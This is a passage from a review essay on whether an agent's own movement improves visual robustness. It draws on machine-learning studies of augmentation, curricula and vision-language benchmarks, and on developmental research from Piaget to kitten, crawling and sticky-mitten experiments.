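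The amount of experience also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the best rule minimises its own length plus the length of the corrections it needs. In the cup example with random backgrounds, the corrections take about 0.85 bits per object under the background rule and 0.47 under the shape rule. If the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to write down, its total becomes shorter after about 2,600 objects. Before the learner moves anything, the background rule is both shorter and more accurate, so no amount of data would favour shape. Marty and colleagues also predict that limited data can sometimes protect a learner from complicated but unreliable cues, because the corrections saved would not make up for the longer rule.

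### The same trick without a body

The obvious objection is that a programmer can paste cups onto random backgrounds, and no robot has to carry anything. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, work out when this is a proper substitute. Researchers call such changes to training pictures data augmentation. To break the link between cows and pastures in the real world, someone would have to take a cow to a desert. Altering the pictures has the same effect if

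alter(picture of object and background) = picture of object and changed background

Changing the finished picture has to give the same result as changing the scene before taking the picture. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly describes augmentation as intervening on a picture's style while leaving its content unchanged.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026) show how well this can work in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. Their method trains a small network to find the object in each picture, fills the hole it leaves, and pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on water or land, training only on birds in their usual surroundings. On the worst combination of bird and background, a standard ResNet-50 was right 33.4% of the time, and one trained with swapped backgrounds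 was right 92.2% of the time. The object finder needed only 287 pictures with roughly marked birds.

Earlier researchers had made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the remedy closely imitates how they built the test. The gain was smaller on pictures of dogs from an image generator. In the hardest version, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, while CLIP scored 79.9% without any special training. The kind of alteration also matters. When Roder and Schweighofer blended pictures together and changed their colours instead, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination fell to 15.9%. They suspect this made the network rely even more on backgrounds.

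The best reply on behalf of acting is that augmentation works when somebody already knows what to vary. Ilse and colleagues concede that designers usually can't check whether they have altered every misleading feature, or whether they have damaged the object too. They partly automate the choice by trying ten alterations and keeping those that make it hardest to tell which source a picture came from. But a person still has to write the list of alterations and provide pictures from several sources. An agent that carries a cup around the house changes the background, lighting and distance together, and nobody has to identify them as problems first.

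However, an agent can vary only what it can move. It can take a cup to the garden but not a cow to the desert. There is also no reason in this mechanism to expect resistance to pixel noise or adversarial examples, because carrying a cup does not teach a learner to ignore either. An agent might become used to some noise and motion blur from a real camera, but so would a static classifier trained on the same footage. Adversarial attacks are even harder to learn to resist this way, since they search for changes that ordinary movement is unlikely to produce. Training that helps with new backgrounds may not suit adversarial tests either, since *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that classification under distribution shift and adversarial robustness benefit from different degrees of preference for simple rules.

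The mechanism also gives no advantage to choosing one's own actions. If acting helps mainly by breaking correlations between objects and backgrounds, a yoked learner, which receives the same input without choosing the actions, should do as well as the acting one, since the background would be equally uninformative to both.

### Many views of one object

When an agent walks round a chair, its view of the front changes gradually into a view of the back, so the agent can learn that both views belong to one object without anyone labelling either. This might help with recognising objects from unusual viewpoints, where static models perform poorly.

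*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) argues that an agent has to interact with its surroundings to discover their symmetries and can't do so from static observations alone. A symmetry here is a change, such as a turn or a shift, that leaves the underlying structure of the world the same. If this is right, unrelated photographs are not enough. But a recording that shows each action with the view before and after it might contain the same information as interaction, so the argument does not rule out a yoked learner that receives a record of the actions. Ordinary video also connects views, but it doesn't identify which changes came from the observer's movement.

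### Looking for what is missing

A network learns very little from its thousandth picture of a mug from the front. An agent that notices it is bad at recognising mugs from below can pick one up and look. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System A could direct this search with its uncertainty, its prediction errors or its rate of progress. These signals lead to different behaviour. A learner that always goes where its predictions fail could get stuck watching leaves in the wind, which it will never predict well. A learner that follows its rate of progress avoids this, because its predictions of random movement don't improve.

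Here, an acting learner could have an advantage over a yoked one, which learns from a recording of the acting learner's data. The acting learner chose that data to fill gaps in its own knowledge, and the yoked learner may have different gaps. The comparison can detect this advantage only if the two networks start from different random values. Two identical networks that learned in the same way from the same recording would always have the same gaps, so they would tie even if choosing one's own data were very useful.

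Even so, a learner may not have to act during training to benefit from acting later. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert. In their simplest task, five variables influenced one another in a hidden pattern that changed each time. The expert first altered every variable to see its effects, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. The recordings never showed variable D influencing variable E. When the researchers then tested the agent on systems where D did influence E, it ran its own experiments, found the link and came close to the highest possible reward.

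The agent had to intervene during the test because watching was not enough, but it had learned how to experiment without running any experiments itself. A vision system might likewise learn from recordings to step sideways when it can't tell what something is. Someone still has to act to make the recordings, although one set could train any number of learners.

### Consequences that correct errors

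When an agent misjudges what it sees, it may miss the object or bump into it, which provides a correction without a teacher. Smith and Gasser's best example is a study of transparent boxes. Nine-month-olds find it harder to get a toy out of a transparent box than an opaque one, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the plastic instead of looking for the opening. Smith and two colleagues gave 8-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, those given transparent ones quickly found the opening in a transparent box, while the others failed.

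Smith and Gasser conclude that the babies had learned through touch to recognise a clear solid surface by sight. That is plausible, but both groups of babies had handled buckets. The experiment therefore shows that experience with transparent things helps, but does not separate the effect of handling them from the effect of watching. A third group that only watched someone else's hands stop at the plastic would have been a useful control.

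The consequences of an action also correct only the mistakes that affect what the agent is doing. A robot that misjudges the position of a glass door handle will miss it, but one that mistakes a mug for a cup can still pick it up and fill it. Learning from consequences should therefore help most with judging distance, solidity and which parts of an object a hand can use, and less with naming an object's category, which is what most robustness tests measure.

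### Does easy input first help?

Training in stages could help because what a network learns first affects what it learns next. A blurred picture contains little fine texture, so a network that starts with blurred pictures has to rely on outlines and large shapes, and it may keep doing so when the pictures become sharp. But blur doesn't remove every shortcut. A blurred meadow is still green, so starting with blurred pictures wouldn't stop a network from identifying cows by the grass around them and missing a cow on a beach.

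Training on easy pictures before hard ones has mostly not helped in tests on standard image classification. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 models. Their main comparison used 180 schedules that gradually added pictures to the training set, from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. With ordinary amounts of training, the three orders did about equally well and hardly better than standard training. Since random order worked as well as the others, any small benefit probably came from the growing training set. Easy-to-hard order did help when they cut training to a twentieth of its usual length or less, or when some labels were wrong.

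They measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so they could have missed an effect on robustness. They also ordered pictures by difficulty without changing how sharp the pictures were. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. It predicts that order speeds up learning but has little effect on the final result, at least when each example appears once. Order helps most in tasks with many irrelevant features, such as recognizing objects in a cluttered room.

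*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a small experiment on people. The 207 participants sorted eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but the exceptions came mostly late, mostly early, or evenly spread, depending on the participant. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs.

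| Share that ended up using the rule and its exceptions | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions mostly late | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Evenly spread | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions mostly early | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The evenly spread condition is a shuffled control, so this result is evidence that order itself matters. Rubruck and colleagues attribute the effect to a general preference for simple rules. When a network settles on one feature, it compresses the others until they produce almost no activity. Training then barely corrects them, which makes them hard to recover. Adding exceptions gradually helps the learner recover them.

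In this task the simple rule stayed mostly right, unlike a shortcut. A network learning to recognize cows would probably find pictures with grass easiest, and starting with them could teach it to rely on the grass. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how this might still turn out well. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the pictures that fit it produce little error, so the few that contradict it have more influence on training. This requires the data to include some cows on beaches, and the effect appears only in sufficiently capable models. Whether starting with easy input leads to general features therefore depends on what makes the input easy.

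Smith and Gasser mention earlier networks that learned a task only when the examples went from easy to difficult. They say that some critics called this cheating, presumably because the experimenter had done part of the work. They answer that a baby's own development sets the order of its lessons, so nobody has to arrange them. That answer would also cover a robot with a growing body, but not a program that blurs pictures on a schedule.

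### Learning after deployment

No training set can contain everything, so a robot will eventually meet things it can't recognise. *A call for embodied AI* (2024), a position paper, argues that agents should therefore keep learning from the world while retaining what they already know. Dupoux and colleagues likewise argue that a bigger training set can't fix the problem, because the world always contains rare cases and keeps changing.

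Networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning, so changing stages risks erasing what they learned in the earlier stage. In the bug experiment, people who met the exceptions early drifted back to the simple rule as the exceptions became rarer. The share following the rule alone rose from 1.4% in the first block of trials to 36.1% in the fourth. The cup learner could relapse in the same way if it spent its first year moving cups to random places and its second leaving them on desks. The background rule would be right 95% of the time in the second year, and further training would push the learner back towards it.

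The usual way to reduce forgetting is to store old examples and mix them into later training, or to slow down changes to the parts of the network that matter most for old tasks. But mixing works against having stages, because the more old material a learner replays, the more its training resembles the shuffled control.

Even a learner that adapts quickly may not be robust by the standard tests, which measure whether it gets the picture right the first time. Suppose the background-using cup learner moves to the office where the background agrees with the label only 5% of the time. It makes mistakes, notices them, and switches to shape after 50 objects. It gets about 86% of its first 1,000 objects right, close to the 90% of a learner that used shape from the beginning, but only two or three of the first 50. This may be acceptable for a robot that sorts crockery, and fast repair is useful in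 its own right. But a car has to recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar setting on the first attempt, so a test of an adapting agent should report separate scores for before and after any adaptation.

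## Piaget's stages as a model, and what later research left of them

Engineers who want a machine to learn in stages often cite Jean Piaget (1896–1980), the Swiss psychologist who proposed the best-known theory of how children's thinking develops. He held that children learn by acting and that this takes them through stages in a fixed order. Later psychologists kept some of the theory and rejected much of the rest, so engineers who base a machine's training on it may copy a part that psychologists have rejected.

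### Schemes and what changes them

Piaget's basic unit is the scheme, an organised way of acting or thinking that a child can apply to many things. A baby who can grasp a rattle has a grasping scheme and will try it on spoons and beards. Assimilation means applying an existing scheme to something new. Accommodation means changing a scheme when it fails. For instance, a baby who can't grasp a wide ball with one hand may learn to use two. Equilibration is the process that keeps assimilation and accommodation in balance. A child who meets something that doesn't fit can ignore it, force it into an old scheme, or change the scheme.

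Over the years, these changes add up to four stages.

| Stage | Usual age | What the child can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to 2 | Knows things by sensing and acting on them | Words and mental images, until near the end |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | Talks, pretends, thinks in images | Conservation; seeing things from another person's position |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 11 | Reasons logically about real things | Reasoning about purely hypothetical cases |
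| Formal operational | From about 11 | Reasons about abstract and hypothetical cases | |

Conservation is the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. If an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, most children under seven say there is now more water.

Piaget divided the sensorimotor stage into six substages. He tracked infants' progress through them partly by their grasp of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight.

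| Age in months | How the infant acts | When a toy disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Reflexes such as sucking and grasping | No reaction |
| 1–4 | Repeats pleasing movements of its own body | Looks briefly at the place where the toy was |
| 4–8 | Repeats actions that have interesting effects | Retrieves a partly covered toy but not a fully covered one |
| 8–12 | Combines actions, such as lifting a cloth to grasp a toy | Finds a covered toy but makes the A-not-B error |
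| 12–18 | Varies its actions to see what happens | Follows moves it can see but not hidden ones |
| 18–24 | Works things out before acting | Works out where a toy went during a hidden move |

In the A-not-B error, an infant finds a toy several times at place A, watches an adult hide it at place B, and reaches for A again. Piaget took this to mean that the infant did not yet think of the toy as a separate thing with its own location.

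### How a stage differs from a training schedule

A training schedule changes the learner's input at times an engineer has chosen, while the learner's design and learning rule usually stay the same. In Piaget's theory, the child's surroundings may stay the same while the mental structure that interprets them changes because of the child's own failures. A fully covered toy poses no problem for a newborn, who expects nothing of it, but it does for a baby who has started to search. The order of development also follows from the abilities themselves, because a baby must be able to lift and grasp before it can lift a cloth to get a toy.

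A yoked control could test whether this self-timing matters. One learner would move on in response to its own failures, and a second would receive the same experiences at the same times, regardless of its own failures. If they did equally well, an engineer could use a fixed schedule.

Piaget did not explain how a failure produces a new structure, which makes his theory hard to program. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He argued that if children learn a concept by testing guesses about it, they must already be able to form those guesses, so the testing can't be what gives them the power to express the concept. The paper notes that Fodor didn't explain where that power comes from either.

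### Infants who look longer

Piaget's tests of object permanence required infants to search with their hands, so an infant who knew that a toy was under a cloth but couldn't plan how to remove the cloth would fail. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided this problem by measuring how long five-month-olds looked at an event. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In one event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other, it swung all the way, apparently through the space where the box stood. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though the full swing was the movement they had grown bored with. Baillargeon later reported the effect in some infants of three and a half months, several months younger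 than Piaget's infants were when they began to search.

Critics offered simpler explanations. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants look longer at a full swing because it contains more movement. Others argued that infants prefer to watch a familiar event until they have fully lost interest in it, and the full swing was also the familiar event. Baillargeon could cite control conditions in which the box was not in the way and infants no longer preferred the full swing.

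Her 1986 experiment is harder to explain away. Infants of six and eight months saw a box either on a track or just beside it. A screen then hid the box, and a toy car rolled along the track, behind the screen and out the other side. The visible movement was the same in both cases, but the infants looked longer when the box should have blocked the car. They seem to have remembered where the hidden box was. That doesn't show that they understood permanence as a two-year-old does, since a faint memory might be enough to hold their gaze but not to guide a search.

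Most of these experiments tested a few dozen infants in one laboratory, so large replications are important. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, has run several. Its first, published in 2020, measured looking time in 2,329 infants at 67 laboratories. It confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, but the effect was about half as large as earlier studies had suggested. A later ManyBabies study failed to replicate a well-known finding that infants prefer a puppet that helps another to one that hinders it; about 49% chose the helper, no better than chance. Neither study involved hidden objects, and the second measured which puppet infants chose, not how long they looked. Still, they are a reason to expect smaller effects in Baillargeon's experiments than first reported, and to put more trust in findings that several different designs support, such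 as early memory for hidden objects. In experiments from the 1980s, for instance, five-month-olds reached in the dark for objects they had seen before the lights went out.

### Core knowledge

Spelke's broader hypothesis, known as core knowledge, is that infants start with basic systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. The object system treats a thing as a connected whole that moves along an unbroken path and can't pass through another solid thing. Infants would not have to discover these principles by handling toys, because they would already need them to see the toys as separate objects.

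Core knowledge could matter for machine vision even though it doesn't include the names of things. A learner that already assumes objects persist can recognize that a cup passing behind a teapot is the same cup when it comes out, which gives it two views of one object without a label. But the hypothesis leaves open how much of this knowledge comes from evolution. Luo, Li and Deng point out that infants may acquire knowledge that looks innate through general learning in their first months. Baillargeon's youngest infants were over three months old, so they could have learned it this way.

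Core knowledge also gives Piaget's idea of learning from failure a better starting point, because infants must already expect something before an event can violate their expectations. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a wall, or a toy that seemed to float without support. The infants then learned new facts about these objects better than about objects that had behaved normally. They also tended to bang the object that had seemed to pass through a wall and drop the one that had seemed to float, as if testing whether the first was solid and whether the second would fall.

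### The A-not-B error without a hidden object

Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, whose lessons from babies appear in the previous section, rejected both explanations of the A-not-B error. In their dynamic systems theory, behaviour emerges from the body, the task and recent history together, and need not depend on a separate piece of knowledge that the infant has or lacks. They and their colleagues produced the error without hiding anything. An experimenter waved one of two lids and put it down, and infants who had repeatedly reached for lid A still reached for it after seeing lid B waved. Standing the infant up between the A trials and the B trials greatly reduced the error, presumably because the memory of reaching while seated no longer matched the infant's posture.

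In their model, the sight of the experimenter's action at B pulls the infant's hand towards B but fades, while the memory of earlier reaches pulls it towards A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pull towards B starts at 8 and halves every second, while the pull towards A stays at 3. The infant will reach correctly if allowed to move within about 1.4 seconds and will make the error after that. If an older infant's pull towards B halves only every three seconds, that infant can wait about 4.2 seconds and still reach correctly. Adele Diamond found a similar pattern in real infants in 1985, when the delay needed to produce the error grew from under 2 seconds at seven and a half months to over 10 seconds at twelve months.

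Unlike Piaget's explanation, the model explains why the error depends on posture and delay. It is less useful for explaining the looking-time results, where infants do not reach at all. For anyone building a staged machine, it means an apparent jump to a new stage may come from a gradual change, such as a memory that lasts a little longer.

### Uneven progress

Children usually understand conservation of number first, conservation of weight a couple of years later, and conservation of volume later still, although the logic is the same each time. Piaget called this unevenness horizontal décalage, but the name does not explain it. If a stage were a single structure of thought, a child who reached it should apply it everywhere. Children's answers also depend on how adults ask the question. A child who hears the same question before and after liquid is poured may take the repetition as a hint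 that the first answer was wrong.

Robert Siegler found that even the same child uses different strategies on the same task. Young children learning to add may count on their fingers, count aloud or remember the answer, and they often solve the same sum in different ways on different days. Siegler described development as overlapping waves, in which several strategies coexist, better ones gradually become more common, and old ones can persist for years. When he and Eric Jenkins followed four- and five-year-olds for about eleven weeks, the children often discovered a better way to add while working on sums they could already solve, so failure can't be the only cause of change.

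Most researchers no longer believe that the whole mind develops in uniform stages, or that newborns have reflexes but no knowledge of objects. Luo, Li and Deng note that even researchers who build on Piaget have largely given up the word "stage". The idea that abilities within a domain develop in a consistent order has held up better. Children can follow a toy's visible moves before they can work out its hidden ones, and carrion crows acquire these abilities in nearly the same order, which suggests that some tasks depend on others.

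Researchers also still regard action as a source of knowledge, though no longer as the only one, since infants know something about hidden objects before they can search for them. They also still accept that learners create their own next problems, as when a baby who starts to crawl meets stairs and closed doors. These ideas support advancing each skill when the skills it depends on are ready, rather than moving a whole machine from one stage to the next on a fixed date.

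### Piaget's tasks as tests for machines

Engineers have built robots on Piaget's ideas, but researchers have also given his tasks to models that never went through stages. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues) describes a set of tests for a US defence research programme on machine common sense. The systems were given video clips and had to signal whether each event was plausible. In one test, an object passed behind two screens, and in the impossible version it didn't appear in the gap between them. The researchers also varied how the object moved, whether screens were present, and whether the system had trained on the object. Every system tested was more likely to classify a normal event as impossible than an impossible event as normal. A system with this bias would seem good at detecting violations if it were tested only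 on impossible events.

In 2024, Luo, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* that vision-language models generally did well on conservation of volume and solid quantity but poorly on number and length. They concluded that the models understood that pouring or reshaping can be reversed but did not understand what quantity is.

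*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, gives reason to doubt that conclusion. They tested 112 models on 192 videos in which an amount stayed the same and 192 matching ones in which it changed. A model that always answers "the same" scores 50% overall but never gets both videos in a pair right. Many of the models came close to this, and 82 of them scored below 10% on pairs. Six people got about 98% of single questions right. When the researchers replaced the video frames with blank white images, models still answered "the same" in roughly 70% to 85% of cases, so the wording of the question evidently suggested the answer. With the real videos, models were right on only about 60% of the trials where the amount stayed the same, so the images often led them away from the correct answer.

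In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out how something looks from another position. Each picture showed a card printed with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey on the far side, and the models had to say what the monkey saw. The 103 models averaged 9% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing, and about three-quarters of all answers gave the view from the camera. Preschool children make the same error, but perhaps for a different reason. In a further test, 24 models recognised that the monkey's view was different in 90% of their answers, but only 26% of their answers were correct when they had to rotate the characters.

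The scoring may also have made the models look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey behind it, but their correct answer turns the characters upside down, so that "d" becomes "p". Someone across a table would see this if the card lay flat. A monkey behind an upright card would see its back, or a mirror image if the print showed through.

### Did the models skip a stage?

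*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest comparison. The researchers tested 230 models with 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, which they assigned to Piaget's stages. They concluded that models do well on late abilities and poorly on early ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a child. The table averages their reported scores for people and three of the models by stage, in per cent, without correcting for guessing.

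| Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 84 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Concrete operational | 86 | 57 | 71 | 67 |
| Formal operational | 87 | 87 | 90 | 58 |

GPT-4o and o1 matched or beat people only on the last stage, as Li and colleagues say. But GPT-4o was worst at the middle stage, not the earliest, sensorimotor one. Within the sensorimotor stage, it matched people at finding object boundaries (87% against 86%) but fell far behind on object permanence (53% against 88%). QVQ-72B shows the opposite trend. It is one of seven models, out of 30 with detailed scores, that were much better at taking another's viewpoint than at judging intentions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but such large exceptions would be surprising if skipping early stages were a general feature of how models learn.

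Luo, Li and Deng argue that missing core knowledge makes models brittle. Children build complex abilities on simple ones, so a model that has the complex abilities without the simple ones would fail when small details change. They offer three possible reasons why the knowledge is missing. The models may lack built-in systems for objects and number, they may have the knowledge but be unable to retrieve it, or they may have been trained on simple and abstract material together, in no particular order. Only the third reason is about stages. The second has some support from Li and colleagues, who found that adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised accuracy by more than 6%. But such a description might also help a model that had never learned the concept.

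The other possibility is that the tests require different abilities from a machine. A model may be able to answer a question about intentions or tools from what people have written, but to answer one about a shuffled cup, it has to follow the cup. Piaget's order describes what is hard for a child, who can handle cups long before reading about tools. That order need not hold for a model trained on text and pictures from the web.

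*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on the same six kinds of task. Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for models too, and the match was closer for larger models. This doesn't fit a simple reversal of development, although six tasks are few for a correlation. The clearest mismatch was that models did very well on vocabulary but performed at about chance on mental rotation. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better on solid ones.

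The way a model has to answer can also affect its score. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles such as following a tangled line. The best model in January 2026 scored 49.7%, behind both six-year-olds and adults, who scored 94.1%. When Chen and colleagues let image generators draw their answers instead of putting them into words, they saw promising gains on tracing lines and spotting small differences, though the results were unreliable. Some of the models' apparent visual weakness may therefore come from having to describe the answer in words.

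The models probably do have trouble with rotation and with following an amount as it changes, because the problem appears in several tests with different designs. The claim that skipped stages cause brittleness has much weaker support. The models in these studies did not vary in whether they had gone through stages, so their scores can't show what skipping them does. To find out, researchers would have to give three groups of models the same material on hidden and solid objects, the first group before everything else, the second mixed in throughout, and the third at the end, while a fourth group received unrelated material instead. They would then change small details in the later tasks and compare how much each group's accuracy fell. If the first three groups did equally well and all did better than the fourth, the benefit would have come from the content rather than from learning it at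 a particular stage.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, have tried part of this. They made 1.5 million short animations of objects that roll behind screens, drop through holes or collide, and used them to train a model that continues videos. Twenty people compared its clips with those of 13 other models without knowing which model had made each clip. They ranked it first among the four models that work by continuing a clip, and third overall. Its rating implies that people would prefer its clips to those of either higher-ranked model about 44% of the time. The result shows that a model can learn these events by watching, without acting or stages. But the test clips came from the same 150 animation programs as the training clips, so it doesn't show whether the model would become more robust at anything else.

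## How infants' and young animals' own movement shapes what they see and learn

If acting helps a learner to see, a young animal that can't move itself should end up seeing worse than one that can, even when both get the same views. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this on kittens in 1963. Since then, researchers have helped babies move or grasp before they could do so unaided, raised chicks with a single object to look at, and put cameras on toddlers' heads. Many of these studies measure how the young use their sight, for example to avoid a drop or search in the right place, and fewer measure whether they recognise things, which is the ability the robustness gap concerns.

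### Two kittens and a carousel

Held and Hein kept kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they put them in pairs into a lit drum with striped walls. A bar on a central post joined the two kittens. As one walked, the bar carried the other around in a gondola. The riding kitten served as a yoked control, since it saw much the same stripes pass in much the same way as the walking kitten did.

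They then placed each kitten on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with one side that looks solid and another that looks like a steep drop. The walkers chose the solid-looking side, while the riders showed no sign of telling the two apart. Held proposed that an animal learns to use its eyes by matching its own movements with the changes in view that follow. A riding kitten sees the changes but has no movements to match them with.

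The riders may have seen better than this suggests. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, repeat an objection that both kittens may have seen the same thing, and that the riders just hadn't learned which leg movements went with it. The riders caught up after only two days of running free in a lit room, which fits this objection.

Kittens that ride instead of walking may also learn less because they are bored. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later experiment that gave kittens that couldn't walk something to interest them. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others could start their own go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. These kittens later told the two sides of the cliff apart, while kittens that had similar light but less to hold their attention did not. The team concluded that the difference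 came from attention, not walking. But the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and that movement may have been necessary.

Held's group had already ruled out the idea that riders were generally listless or timid. They let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kitten passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, whereas a listless kitten would have failed with both. Attention could still explain the result, because a kitten may have looked less carefully whenever it was riding.

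Riding may even have slowed later learning. Kittens that had first been riders needed more hours of walking to learn to stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. A rider can push with its legs without changing anything it sees, so it may learn that its movements have no effect. If so, a yoked control can exaggerate the benefit of acting, because the yoking itself holds the learner back.

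A modern version with mice has the same weakness. Each mouse ran on a trackball in front of a screen. One mouse's steps moved the scene. Its partner saw the same scene whatever it did, while its own ball turned in the same way. The partner's visual cortex developed abnormally, but Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that its movements had no steady relation to what it saw, so it lacked that regularity as well as control over the scene.

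To avoid this problem, Froese and Ortiz-Garin seated 35 pairs of blindfolded adults on opposite sides of a box. Both partners held sensors attached to one sliding bar, which vibrated according to the distance of objects on top of the box. One partner slid the bar and the other let their hand move with it, so both made the same movements, unlike Held and Hein's kittens. Both then judged which of two objects was wider. Controlling the bar gave no detectable advantage. However, the study tested touch in adults, and some of them used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space, so it is weak evidence about how the young learn to see.

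Held's experiments on adults also have a mixed record. People wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether someone else pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Held's group concluded that people had to practise walking, the movement that the prisms had disturbed. However, Bermejo and colleagues list several later studies that found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few in which people adapted without moving at all.

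### What crawling changes

Babies start to crawl at different ages, so researchers can compare babies of the same age with different amounts of crawling experience. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews what changes with that experience. A baby who has just begun to crawl will go straight over the edge of a bed unless someone stops it. Within two to four weeks of starting to crawl, babies avoid such drops.

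Babies can see a drop before they can crawl. When researchers lowered six-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl towards the solid-looking side of a visual cliff, the babies stretched out their arms to meet the surface. Over the deep side, they kept their arms in and landed happily on their bellies. Falls don't explain why babies later become wary of drops, since those who have fallen more are hardly more careful.

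Campos and a colleague proposed that crawling teaches babies to use visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from the scene streaming past. Adults notice it when a train on the next track pulls out and they feel that their own train is moving. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surfaces are suddenly far away, so the streaming almost stops, while the muscles and inner ear still signal movement. This mismatch makes a baby feel unsteady only if the baby has come to rely on the streaming.

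Audun Dahl and colleagues tested this idea in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013). They randomly assigned babies who could not yet crawl either to drive a small powered vehicle with a joystick or to have no such training. They then sat each baby in a small room with sliding side walls. When the walls moved, the drivers swayed more than the untrained babies. The drivers' hearts also reacted more strongly to the deep side of the cliff than to the shallow side, and the effect of driving on this wariness depended on how much they swayed with the walls.

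Random assignment makes this the best evidence that a baby's own movement causes a change in how it uses vision. But the comparison babies did not ride in the vehicle. Being carried by an adult, as babies are every day, is not equivalent, because a carried baby often looks sideways or at nothing in particular, so its view doesn't change in step with its motion. The study had no group of babies who faced forwards in the vehicle while it repeated another baby's route, so the benefit could come from the steady forward view rather than from controlling the vehicle.

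*Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* suggests that driving a vehicle works because babies who control it attend more to what they see, and because it supports them and leaves them free to look around.

Crawlers are also better at finding hidden things. In one study of babies aged eight and a half months, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker found a toy at its second hiding place after a three-second delay. Only 13% of those who could not yet move around did. In Beijing, where babies began to crawl two to four months later than in North America, the improvement came later too. Experiments with the powered vehicle had shown a causal link for wariness of heights, but Anderson and colleagues caution that nobody had shown that crawling causes better searching.

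The result most relevant to machine vision comes from an experiment in which researchers hid an object under one of two cups, then moved the baby round to the other side of the table. Babies who crawled on hands and knees found the object 72% of the time, compared with 25% for babies who didn't crawl. When the researchers turned the table instead, crawling made no difference. Crawlers had apparently learned how places shift when they themselves move, which is a narrower skill than coping with any change of view.

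Babies who crawled on their bellies did hardly better than non-crawlers in either kind of search, although they moved themselves and chose where to go. The usual explanation is that crawling this way takes so much effort that babies have little attention left for their surroundings. The psychologist Richard Walk, who ran the experiment with the toy cars, thought that moving mostly serves to direct attention and that "the motor activity itself seems to contribute little". If he was right, a machine would need good control of where it looks more than it would need the ability to move around.

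### Hands that turn things over

Three-month-olds can't yet pick up toys on their own. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave babies of about this age Velcro-covered mittens and toys that stuck to them, so the babies could pick the toys up. After roughly ten minutes of practice a day for two weeks, these babies explored toys more, by eye and by hand, than babies without the practice. In 2010, Klaus Libertus and Needham added a group whose mittens didn't stick and whose parents moved the toys for them. Only the babies with sticky mittens went on to reach more. This comparison is close to a yoked control, although the parents did not copy another baby's exact movements.

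Other researchers have had less success with sticky mittens. In 2015, Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and a colleague found that they gave babies no advantage over plain mittens in learning to reach. A year later, Corbetta, Williams and another colleague reported that it was unclear whether the mittens helped without parents' encouragement. Part of the original benefit may therefore have come from parents pointing at the toy and cheering. The main results also concern reaching and interest in objects, so even a solid effect would not show that babies who grasp early recognise objects better.

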